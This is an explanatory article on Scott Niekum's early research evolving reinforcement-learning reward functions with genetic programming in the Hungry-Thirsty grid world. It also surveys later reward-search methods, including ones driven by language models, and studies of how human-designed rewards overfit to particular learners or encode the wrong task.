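# Scott Niekum's early work on evolving reward functions with genetic programming

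## Why an agent might learn better from a reward other than its task's own

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot in a maze, its position), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. The agent tries to maximise the reward it accumulates over time, and in doing so learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Most work in the field treats the reward function as a given part of the problem. In 2010 and 2011 Scott Niekum, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked on a way to search automatically for a better one.

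Niekum began the doctorate in September 2009 under Andrew Barto, who had written a standard reinforcement learning textbook with Richard Sutton. They worked on the project with Lee Spector, a specialist in genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by selection and mutation. The main publication was a journal article by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. Niekum (2010) stated the motivating question most directly in a two-page abstract, *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, which asks whether a given problem has an alternate reward function from which the agent learns faster than from the original one.

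Barto, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, the latter two of the University of Michigan, had already shown that an agent could learn better from a reward other than its task's own. Niekum used their framework and test problem.

### The task metric and the reward

A designer usually has some measure of how well an agent did over its lifetime, such as the number of meals it ate, called the task metric or fitness. The obvious reward function, the task-based reward, rewards the agent for exactly what the metric counts. But the metric scores a whole lifetime after it ends, while the reward arrives at every step and determines what the agent learns next.

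Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two and turned the choice of reward function into an optimisation problem. A longer journal version, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives the definition that amounts to this:

r* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], where r ranges over R, E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its settings, R is the set of reward functions being considered, and E is an environment drawn from a probability distribution P. ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the process of agent A learning from reward function r in environment E, and h is one life history produced by that process, from the first random step to the last. F(h) is the history's fitness, meaning its score on the task metric, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and histories. So r* is the reward function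 in R that gives the agent the highest average fitness.

The set R has to include the task-based reward, so r* can never do worse than it. Whether r* does better depends on the learner. Because h covers the agent's whole life, mistakes made while learning lower a reward function's fitness, and good behaviour that would emerge only after that life ends adds nothing to it. Singh and colleagues grant that with enough time, a stationary environment and an algorithm sure to converge, a task-based reward would lead to the fitness-maximising policy. An alternate reward compensates for some limit of the agent, such as a short life, poor exploration or incomplete information. The definition includes A because a different algorithm or learning rate may change which reward function is best.

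### Hungry-Thirsty

The test problem, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 6-by-6 grid world. Walls with gaps divide it into four 3-by-3 rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another, which gives 12 possible placements, and neither moves during the agent's life. The agent can eat, drink, or move north, south, east or west, though a move sometimes fails and leaves it in place.

Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it sates hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. Each step with sated hunger adds one to fitness, while drinking adds nothing directly. A life lasts 75,000 steps.

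The task is difficult because the agent can become thirsty while walking between the two corners. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), a later paper co-written by Niekum, gives the distance as 5 steps in the best placement and 16 in the worst. Even if no move fails, the agent has about a 59 per cent chance of still being free of thirst after 5 steps, and about a 19 per cent chance after 16.

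Singh and colleagues used Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action there. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later reward count slightly less. The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. All entries start at random values between −0.001 and 0.001.

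The state includes the agent's position, but the reward functions in the search could depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define each one. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of these numbers by brute force and kept the one with the highest average fitness.

| State | Task-based reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
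| Sated and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sated, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

In the shorthand of Booth and colleagues these are [0, 0, 1, 1] and [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. The first did very poorly.

Under [0, 0, 1, 1], every reward before the first meal is zero, even after a drink, so the Q-values stay close to their random starting points. To get its first meal, the agent must therefore drink by chance, happen to walk across the grid to the food, and try to eat before thirst returns. The update rule then passes credit for the meal back only one step per visit, so the credit takes much longer to reach the drink that made the meal possible.

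Under the best reward, a hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while thirsty but only 0.01 per step after drinking. Over the ten or so steps that a drink lasts, the difference adds up to about 0.4. The agent benefits straight after drinking, even if it has never eaten, so it can learn the way to the water before its first meal. It then spends much more of its time not thirsty, which is the only condition in which eating works. It also has a reason to leave the water, because when it isn't thirsty, its reward per step is 0.51 higher if it is sated than if it is hungry. That is enough to offset the extra penalty from about a dozen thirsty steps.

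Singh and colleagues plotted fitness against the thirst penalty (the gap between the first two values) and found that fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell on both sides. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but still scored badly, because they rewarded the effects of water so heavily that the agent did not eat often enough. The last two values are in an odd order, with more reward for being sated and thirsty than for being sated and not thirsty. This probably means little, because sated steps were so rare that the analysis left them out.

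Comparing the table's two columns overstates the benefit of the drinking signal, though, because the best reward also penalises hunger, which helps for a reason unrelated to water. Q-values start near zero, so if every hungry step gives a negative reward, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than the untried ones, and it moves on to those. [0, 0, 1, 1] cannot produce this effect, known as optimistic initialisation, because it contains no negative number. A fairer baseline is the best reward function that uses one value for all hungry states and another for all sated ones, with negative values allowed. Its thirst penalty is therefore zero. The best reward also beat this baseline by a highly significant margin, and every reward function that beat it had a positive thirst penalty.

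In his abstract, Niekum calls a reward intrinsic if it is given for something only indirectly related to the final goal, such as drinking when only eating counts. The term is imprecise. In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto called the water reward "extrinsic" and used "intrinsic" only for a second experiment, about opening boxes. A year later Singh and colleagues concluded that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is one of degree.

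### Potential-based shaping

An established method for adding helpful reward already existed, and it came with a guarantee that alternate rewards lack. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving the agent, on top of its ordinary reward, an extra amount for each move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the extra reward, not the fitness F(h). The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. A designer might set it high near the goal and low far away, so that the agent gains a little reward for each step that raises Φ and loses it again for each step that lowers Φ.

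The guarantee holds because, in the discounted sum of the extra reward along a path, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows, so the sum depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same bonus, so the ranking of policies does not change, and the best behaviour under the shaped reward is also the best for the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that an added reward of any other form may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

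Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, then showed that the method adds little for a Q-learner with a table, because changing the initial Q-values can have the same effect. Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward, while another doesn't but starts with its Q-values higher by Φ(s) in each state. Given the same experiences, they make identical updates at every step, because the potential changes both learners' error terms by the same amount, through the reward for the first and through the initial Q-values for the second. If the choice of action depends only on differences between Q-values within a state, as in nearly all common schemes, the two also behave identically.

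*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. That may be fair for modern systems in general, but the Hungry-Thirsty learner meets them. The practical consequence also holds in an experiment from *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where even a potential built from the true optimal values helped an agent on a 25-by-25 grid by an amount that depended on its initial Q-values.

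Wiewiora's result also helps separate the best Hungry-Thirsty reward into two parts. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of 5, since 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, and so it is the same as starting every Q-value 5 points higher. This uniform penalty therefore doesn't change the task. The thirst penalty, which teaches the agent to drink, does change it. It adds an extra 0.04 for every hungry step without thirst, for as long as the agent stays near the water, and no potential can reproduce a bonus that the agent can keep collecting.

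### Giving up the guarantee

Niekum wanted to find reward functions that "define a new problem" whose solution is close to the original problem's but easier to reach. Niekum wrote that shaping rewards, by contrast, do not redefine the problem, and the agent can learn away their effect.

Two experiments in the 2010 journal version show why someone might give an agent a reward other than its task's own. In the first, the agent lives for 20,000 steps among boxes that contain food only during the second half of its life. The best reward function found gives a hungry agent a relatively high reward when a box is half open, so the agent learns to open boxes before the food appears. The effect of a shaping bonus for the same behaviour might not have lasted, because the agent would have had 10,000 steps to learn that opening boxes gets it no food.

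The contrast is starker in the second experiment, where a bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird cannot see the worm until they are on the same square, and it plans with a model that wrongly treats its current observation as complete. With the task-based reward, Singh and colleagues recorded an average fitness of about 1 worm per 10,000 steps, because the bird gets stuck where its model wrongly predicts food. Acting at random yielded about 61. The best reward function, which put most of its weight on actions the bird had not taken recently, yielded about 409. Shaping is meant to preserve the policy that the task-based reward leads to, which for this agent is the one that gets stuck.

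Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best behaviour under the shaped reward is also the best behaviour for the task, so more learning is always safe in the long run. Without that guarantee, further learning takes the agent towards whatever maximises the alternate reward, which may be a different behaviour, such as staying at the water for good. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses that did not come from a potential. A weak learner may never discover such a flaw, so a reward function can look sound until someone uses a better algorithm or gives the agent a longer life.

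The loss did not show in Hungry-Thirsty. In the example policy that Singh and colleagues printed, the agent runs back and forth between food and water, as the task requires. But this reward function is supported only by scores from one kind of learner in one family of small grids, whereas shaping is supported by a theorem. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still thought this was good advice for people who write reward functions by hand. But they argued that an extensive search can depart from it, because the search checks every candidate against fitness and so can find rewards that carry some of the "how" and still serve the goal. The reliability of that check depends on the range of learners and environments it covers.

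## How genetic programming was used to search for rewards, and what it found

Singh and colleagues could test every reward function on their list because each one was only four numbers. The agent has 144 possible states in Hungry-Thirsty (36 squares, hungry or not, thirsty or not). Even if each state could have only one of two rewards, there would be 2¹⁴⁴, or about 10⁴³, candidate reward functions. Niekum pointed out that Singh, Lewis and Barto had wanted to study where rewards come from, not to propose a practical search method. But their results suggested that a search might be worthwhile if someone could make it efficient.

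Genetic programming starts with random programs, keeps the ones that score well and builds new ones from their parts, rather than going through a list of candidates. A short program can use a rule to assign rewards to all 144 states, and its constants can take any value instead of a few preset ones.

### The search, step by step

The method has an inner loop, in which an agent learns from a reward function, and an outer loop, in which a population of reward functions evolves. One generation runs like this:

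1. The system holds a population of programs, which are random at the start.
2. Each program serves as the reward function of a new agent. At every step it takes in state variables, such as hunger and thirst, and its output is the agent's reward.
3. The agent learns by Q-learning for one lifetime, in environments drawn from the 12 placements of food and water.
4. The agent's fitness over that lifetime becomes the program's score.
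5. Programs with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Crossover joins pieces of two parents, and mutation changes a random piece of one. The offspring make up the next generation.

Only the reward function passes from one generation to the next, so whatever an agent learned about the water's location is lost when its life ends.

The scores are noisy because some placements are much easier than others, so a poor program tested on an easy grid can beat a good one tested on a hard grid. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, worked on the same test problem and dealt with this by running every reward function they compared on the same set of placements.

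### How a Push program computes a reward

PushGP, Spector's genetic programming system, evolves programs in a language called Push, whose instructions pass values to each other through stacks. A stack is a pile of values that a program can add to or take from only at the top. Here is an invented example of a reward function, in which "hungry" and "thirsty" are inputs equal to 1 when true and 0 when false:

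1.0 hungry − 0.04 thirsty × −

The program runs from left to right. A number or an input goes on top of the stack, while an arithmetic instruction removes the top two values and puts the result back. For an agent that is both hungry and thirsty, the run looks like this:

| Element | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| hungry | 1.0, 1 |
| − | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0, 0.04 |
| thirsty | 0, 0.04, 1 |
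| × | 0, 0.04 |
| − | −0.04 |

The remaining value, −0.04, is the reward. In general, the program computes 1 − hungry − 0.04 × thirsty, so a hungry agent receives 0.04 more reward per step if it is not thirsty. The best brute-force reward has the same thirst penalty.

If the stack holds too few values for an instruction, Push skips the instruction. Suppose a mutation deletes 0.04 from the example. The program then multiplies 1 − hungry by thirsty, and the final subtraction has only one value left, so Push skips it. The new program still runs, but it rewards the agent only when it is thirsty but not hungry, which happens only when thirst returns just after a meal. An agent would learn badly from this reward, and selection would probably remove the program. Because even a damaged program produces a usable number, PushGP can cut and recombine code quite freely.

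Niekum chose PushGP because it can in principle search over all computable functions and had already produced results that rivalled human designs in several fields. But according to W. Langdon's notes in the Genetic Programming Bibliography, the programs in the reward search handled only floating-point numbers, which made the system much like ordinary genetic programming with arithmetic formulas. The experiments therefore tested evolved formulas but not Push's more unusual abilities, such as letting programs manipulate their own code.

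### Results with two inputs, four inputs and noise

Niekum's two-page abstract compares the evolved rewards with the task-based reward and the best brute-force reward. In the first experiment, the programs took hunger and thirst as inputs, the same two variables the brute-force search had used. The evolved reward gave the agent higher cumulative fitness than either alternative. Niekum's explanation was that evolution found a more refined solution because it was not limited to a coarse set of values.

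In the second experiment, the programs also received the agent's x and y position, and the search found a slightly better reward function. The best four-input reward cannot be worse than the best two-input reward, because a four-input program can ignore the two extra inputs. The experiment therefore tested whether the search could find a good reward function among many more possibilities. The four-input run lagged behind the two-input run until around the tenth generation and then overtook it.

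The abstract does not include the evolved functions, so it is unclear what the winning program used position for. Position can't have helped much, because the food and water change corners between lifetimes and one program has to work for all 12 placements. For example, a program could use position to reward the agent for being in a corner, but not to identify the corners that hold the food and water.

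Two further runs added irrelevant inputs, or distractors, with two in one run and four in the other. Each distractor was a random whole number from 0 to 4. The distractors slowed the search relatively little. A program that uses one gives its agent a noisier reward, which makes learning harder and lowers the program's score, so evolution tends to discard such programs. Niekum took this as a sign that the method may generalise well to larger problems with many variables.

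That was a lot to infer from four distractors. They were also pure noise, the easiest kind of irrelevant input to reject. A variable that correlated with food in most environments but not all would be a harder test. The curves show the best score found so far, which can never fall and, with noisy scoring, partly reflects lucky evaluations. This affects all four runs, so comparing them is still informative, but small differences between them mean little.

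Niekum, Spector and Barto (2011) presented the idea to evolutionary computation researchers in *Evolution of reward functions for reinforcement learning*. This short paper covers the core concepts and motivation and refers readers to a full report for the experimental results.

### Three kinds of problem

The journal article by Niekum and colleagues goes further than the abstract and defines three classes of problem where searching for rewards might be particularly useful: distributions of environments, changing environments, and short agent lifetimes. Each makes the task-based reward less adequate in a different way.

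If there were only one grid, the search could encode the solution in the reward function by giving the agent more reward the closer it came to the food's known position. This fails across many grids, where the reward function can encode only what is true in all of them, such as the fact that thirst prevents eating. The agent has to learn the rest.

If the food and water move halfway through the agent's life, its Q-values lead it to the wrong corners. Under the task-based reward, it again gets nothing for finding water until it has also found food. A penalty for thirst starts to help as soon as the agent takes its first drink at the new location. Potential-based shaping would not help again, because for this kind of learner it is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values, which the agent has already overwritten.

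A slow start under the task-based reward reduces the agent's total only slightly if its life is long. In a short life, it may take up most of the time, and the agent may get its first meal too late to learn from it.

The reported results fit this reasoning. Langdon's notes in the Genetic Programming Bibliography describe the improvement as statistically significant but apparently slight in the static case, and larger in changing environments and with short-lived agents. An alternate reward has less to make up for when an agent lives a long time in a fixed grid.

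Dabney and Barto's work gives another reason to expect small gains in the static case. In Hungry-Thirsty, they tested a simple hand-written reward of 1.0 for becoming sated and −0.1 for everything else. It did about as well as the brute-force reward, although it didn't reward drinking. Their learner differed from Niekum's, but the result suggests that a constant penalty on every other step provides much of the benefit, leaving less for evolution to improve.

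Niekum also hoped that a reward function capturing what environments have in common would help an agent identify useful skills, break large problems into smaller ones and transfer knowledge between tasks. He suggested this as future work and did not test it experimentally. Some later accounts present it as something the method achieved. For example, *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) describes the approach as "allowing for hierarchical decomposition".

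### Addition or replacement

The published descriptions differ on whether the evolved function replaced the task's reward or was added to it. Niekum's abstract and the summary of the journal article both refer to alternate reward functions, and Niekum's aim of defining a new problem suggests replacement. The Genetic Programming Bibliography instead describes a "shaping" function that the system added to the usual reward.

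In Hungry-Thirsty, whether an evolved program replaces the task-based reward or is added to it makes little difference to what the search can find. The task-based reward depends only on hunger, which the programs can read. If a program r works well as a replacement, then a program that computes r minus the task-based reward works equally well as an addition, because the agent receives the same reward at every step. The two versions start from different places, though. With addition, a program that always outputs zero already gives the task-based reward, whereas with replacement the search first has to find a program that rewards sated hunger.

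Nor would addition make this potential-based shaping, because an evolved function of the current state can add any amount and so carries no guarantee.

### Earlier searches and a gradient alternative

David Ackley and Michael Littman had evolved rewards before Niekum, in 1991, using simulated creatures that each had two neural networks. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) explains that one network produced the reward and stayed fixed for life, while the other chose actions and could learn. A creature inherited the weights of both. In 2008, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya used evolution to find rewards for robots. Niekum saw a gap in both studies, because Ackley and Littman had analysed their results only in terms of evolutionary biology, and Uchibe and Doya had explored only shaping rewards.

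Dabney and Barto, working in the same department in the same year, took a different approach. They described evolutionary methods, including Niekum's, as uninformed search, because these methods measure how well a reward function scores but give no information about how to improve it. Their own method computes a direction of improvement. The reward affects the agent's Q-values, which affect its choices, which affect its fitness. The method applies the chain rule to this sequence, working backwards from the last step of the agent's life to the first, to find how a small change in each reward would have changed its fitness. It then adjusts the whole reward function accordingly.

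In Hungry-Thirsty, Dabney and Barto's gradient method needed more than 100 rounds but ran in minutes, while exhaustive and genetic searches took hours. The reward it found did almost as well as the one found by brute force. But the method required a known formula for fitness that was differentiable with respect to the reward function. When an agent never ate during its lifetime, there was no gradient to follow, so Dabney and Barto had to use random steps. Genetic programming needs only a fitness score, and it can choose the form of the reward function as well as its numbers.

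Another of their experiments shows why a search may be necessary. In a grid world with three rooms and one goal, they used the true optimal value of each state as its reward. The agent did worse than with random negative rewards, even though states near the goal have the highest values. It seems to have found a loop of states with positive rewards and stayed there instead of going to the goal.

### From evolved formulas to reward code written by language models

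Several groups later evolved rewards by other means. *Evolutionary approach of reward function for reinforcement learning using genetic programming* (2011) applied the idea to robots, to avoid designing their rewards by trial and error. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, places PushGP between the slow exhaustive search and later work on simulated robots and Atari games, which evolved rewards as symbolic formulas partly so that people could read them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) cites Niekum's 2011 paper as an earlier attempt with a single agent and lets rewards evolve through simulated birth and death.

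Testing each candidate reward took far more computation with larger learners. A Q-learner in Hungry-Thirsty fills a table of 864 entries, one for each of six actions in each of 144 states. Muszyński and colleagues trained neural networks to play the video game Pong, with a million steps between rounds of selection, and limited the search to eight possible rewards. Each gave 0 or 1 depending on whether the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own. When the goal was to keep a rally going, the reward that survived gave the agent 1 both while the ball was between the paddles and when it got past the opponent, although the obvious choice is to reward the agent only while the ball is between the paddles.

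When each test takes this much computation, it helps to propose better candidates. Eureka, a 2023 system, uses a language model to write them. The model reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes a batch of reward functions in Python. An agent trains on each one, and the best goes into the next request along with feedback on the training. A later system, REvolve, brought back a population and has the language model carry out crossover and mutation. Using a language model gives REvolve an advantage over PushGP, because the model can use variable names to guess which variables matter, while PushGP had to find out by trial which ones were noise.

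*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a tree, so the search can return to an earlier reward function that still looks promising. It also uses two kinds of mutation, one that changes the structure of a reward function and one that changes only its weights. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs and combining good candidates. All three roles draw on a shared pool of the five best rewards so far. A search tests 80 candidates, and the learner has no access to the task metric.

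Chang and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a sparse reward for completing the task scores 0 and the reward written by human experts scores 1. Eureka averaged 1.46, RF-Agent 2.15 and R2E 2.49. Most of the margin over the human rewards comes from one task, FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The human reward did so badly there that R2E scored about 8 times as high. Without that task, the averages fall to about 1.13, 1.26 and 1.36, which are still above the human score.

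Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues also score the policy an agent has at the end of training, while Niekum scored the agent's performance over its whole life, including its early mistakes. Fast learning still helps in their systems because training has a fixed length, but poor performance before the end doesn't lower an agent's score.

It is less certain how much of the success comes from evolution itself. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that sampling many independent answers from a language model can often match evolutionary search while using far less text. The main comparison by Chang and colleagues has no baseline of 80 independent candidates, so it cannot rule this out for rewards. Niekum's abstract also does not compare evolution with an equal number of random programs.

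Other recent work broadens the search. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code for robot navigation in three stages and gives the language model several measures of each candidate instead of one score. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the agent's observations together with its reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to language models. It generates reward functions, trains a model on each and ranks them by how well the model then reasons. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closest to Niekum's interest in distributions of environments. The agent trains in one set of environments, and the search selects reward functions by a separate validation score, so a reward function has to do more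 than suit the training environments.

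## Rewards that speed learning but fit one learner or encode the wrong task

A search for reward functions tests its candidates on a particular learner, so the winner may score well partly because it suits that learner. In 2023 Niekum returned to Hungry-Thirsty in a paper with Booth and other colleagues, who studied what happens to a reward function when the learner changes. They list the 2010 article by Niekum, Barto and Spector as the earliest example of automated reinforcement learning, in which a program makes design choices such as the reward. But they mainly studied how people design rewards. Most designers write a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and revise. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 22 had refined their latest reward function by trial and error.

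In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues, who did not include Niekum, judged that 13 of 19 publications on autonomous driving mixed hints about how to drive into the reward for driving well. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave a higher total reward to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked.

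### Two different faults

Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the contexts in which a designer tried out reward functions, and D a wider distribution of contexts. A reward function r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ for which both of these hold:

𝔼[M | r₁, D₁] > 𝔼[M | r₂, D₁]

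𝔼[M | r₁, D] < 𝔼[M | r₂, D]

So r₁ does better in the cases the designer tested but worse overall. Whether a reward function is overfit always depends on which other reward function it is compared with and on the choice of D.

A reward function is an invalid task specification if its best policy differs from the best policy under the task-based reward, regardless of how the agent learns. Booth and colleagues tested for this with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from the full rules of the environment. They then checked whether an agent following that policy ate as much over 100 test episodes as one following the policy for the task-based reward. A reward function encodes the task only if it passes this test for every placement of food and water.

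The policy that maximizes an overfit reward may be exactly right for the task, though some learners are slow to find it. An invalid reward encodes the wrong task, so a better learner only gets closer to the wrong behaviour.

Two reward functions from the experiments show overfitting in isolation. Their values are in the same order as before: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. Each score is the number of sated steps over 2,000 training episodes of 200 steps each, averaged over 1,000 runs and given here as the midpoint of the published range.

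| Learning rate of the Q-learner | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98,000 | 87,000 |
| 0.25 | 54,000 | 77,000 |
| Average of the two | 76,000 | 82,000 |

If both learning rates are equally likely, the reward function in the middle column is overfit to a learning rate of 0.05. It is still a valid specification of the task. It gives −0.05 on every step and an additional 0.55 on each step when the agent is sated. Because every episode has the same length, it ranks policies in the same order as the task-based reward.

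### Changing the settings and the algorithm

For the larger experiment, Booth and colleagues built reward functions from nine possible values per state and removed many that obviously favoured staying at the water, leaving 5,196. They trained a Q-learner ten times on each, under different discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the reward functions by total score in each setting. Then they compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed.

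| Settings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two settings agree on which of two reward functions is better about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten runs give only a rough score, and follow-up tests with 1,000 runs suggest the same. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the top reward function for a setting beat a leading one from another setting. The two exceptions both involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at a discount factor of 0.99. It beat the supposed winner at 0.8, by about 107,000 to 88,000, and roughly tied with the one at 0.5. It did well across discount factors, but not across learning rates. It also has no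 thirst penalty, so in this version of the problem the best reward function found for the usual discount factor gave the agent no signal about drinking.

Results from varying the discount factor are hard to interpret because it affects which policy is best as well as how the agent learns. The reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] scored about 99,000 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only about 10,000 at 0.5. It penalizes a hungry agent more when the agent is not thirsty. At 0.5, a thirsty agent that never drinks can expect a discounted total of −0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.1. If it drinks and walks five steps to the food, the total is about −0.18 even if it does not become thirsty again, because the reward for the first meal is by then discounted to less than 2 per cent of its value. The best policy at 0.5 is therefore never to drink, so the drop in score reflects an invalid specification and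 not just slow learning. The learning-rate results are clearer evidence of overfitting, since a learning rate cannot change which policy is best.

Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning, DDQN (a version of Q-learning with a neural network), and PPO and A2C, which adjust a policy directly. Training each neural-network agent takes minutes, so they used only 107 reward functions, all written by experts in the study described below and valid for the easy placements. Only PPO and A2C ranked the reward functions with any real similarity, with a τ of 0.25. The τ was 0.13 for Q-learning and PPO, and between −0.08 and −0.01 for the other four pairs. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the task-based reward itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], so an alternate reward that compensates for one algorithm's weakness may not help another.

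The most extreme case was [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs the gap shrank, as expected for a case picked for being extreme, but it was still large, at roughly 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C.

### How experts chose their rewards

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 struggled on the 6-by-6 grid, so the remaining 18 used a 4-by-4 grid, where food and water are 3 to 9 steps apart.

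Of the 30 participants, 25 (83 per cent) submitted a reward function that was valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47 per cent) submitted one that was valid when they were farthest apart. All the available algorithms could learn from the task-based reward, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward anyway.

To measure overfitting, the group trained DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings on every reward function that each participant had tried. A participant counted as having overfit if an earlier reward function beat the final one by more than 20,000 sated steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode, with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants, 15 (68 per cent) overfit. One tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

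The 68 per cent figure probably overestimates overfitting as formally defined. It includes every participant whose final choice did worse than a rejected reward under any one of three algorithms, whereas the definition concerns an average. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had overfit. Neither measure used the participant's own algorithm and settings, so neither shows that the rejected reward would have worked better in the original session.

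The invalid rewards had a more specific cause. Most participants (83 per cent) talked about how good it was to be in each state and assigned rewards to match. By this reasoning, being neither hungry nor thirsty gets 1, being both gets −1, and the other states fall in between. One participant arrived at [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] this way. But a small reward collected at every step may add up to more than a large one that takes a long walk to reach. Under that participant's reward function, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

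### One invalid reward worked through

Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. A calculation on the 4-by-4 grid shows that this is valid for neighbouring corners but not for diagonally opposite ones.

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it receives 0.5 per step. Alternatively, it can drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and walk back. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step after the drink. If thirst returns before the agent reaches the food, the agent turns back at once. If the agent reaches the food in time, it eats for ten steps on average, receiving 1.0 on each step except the last, when thirst returns and it receives 0.5. It loses 0.05 on each thirsty step back to the water.

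For food 3 steps away, a successful trip takes 1 + 3 + 10 + 3 = 17 steps on average. The drink and the walk out give a reward of 4 × 0.5 = 2, eating adds 9.5, and the walk back subtracts 0.15, for a total of 11.35. Failed trips are shorter and yield little reward.

| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving before thirst returns | 0.9³ = 73% | 0.9⁹ = 39% |
| Successful trip (average) | 17 steps, reward 11.35 | 29 steps, reward 14.05 |
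| Failed trip (average) | 4.9 steps, reward 0.82 | 9.6 steps, reward 1.89 |
| All trips (average) | 13.7 steps, reward 8.50 | 17.1 steps, reward 6.60 |
| Reward per step when fetching food | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step when staying at the water | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Fetching food is the better choice at 3 steps and the worse one at 9. The calculation ignores discounting and the 200-step limit on episodes, and it counts each drink as one step. Without that step, the two figures for fetching food would rise to about 0.67 and 0.41, but the outcome would be the same.

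By the task metric, the agent should fetch the food in both cases. Even at 9 steps, it would be sated on about 23 per cent of steps, or about 45 times per episode, whereas an agent that stays at the water never eats. The problem is the second number in the reward function, the 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. With the other three values unchanged, it would have to be below about 0.3 for the long trip to earn more reward than staying at the water. P23 remarked during the session that a positive reward in that state could make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food.

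### Whether an automated search inherits these faults

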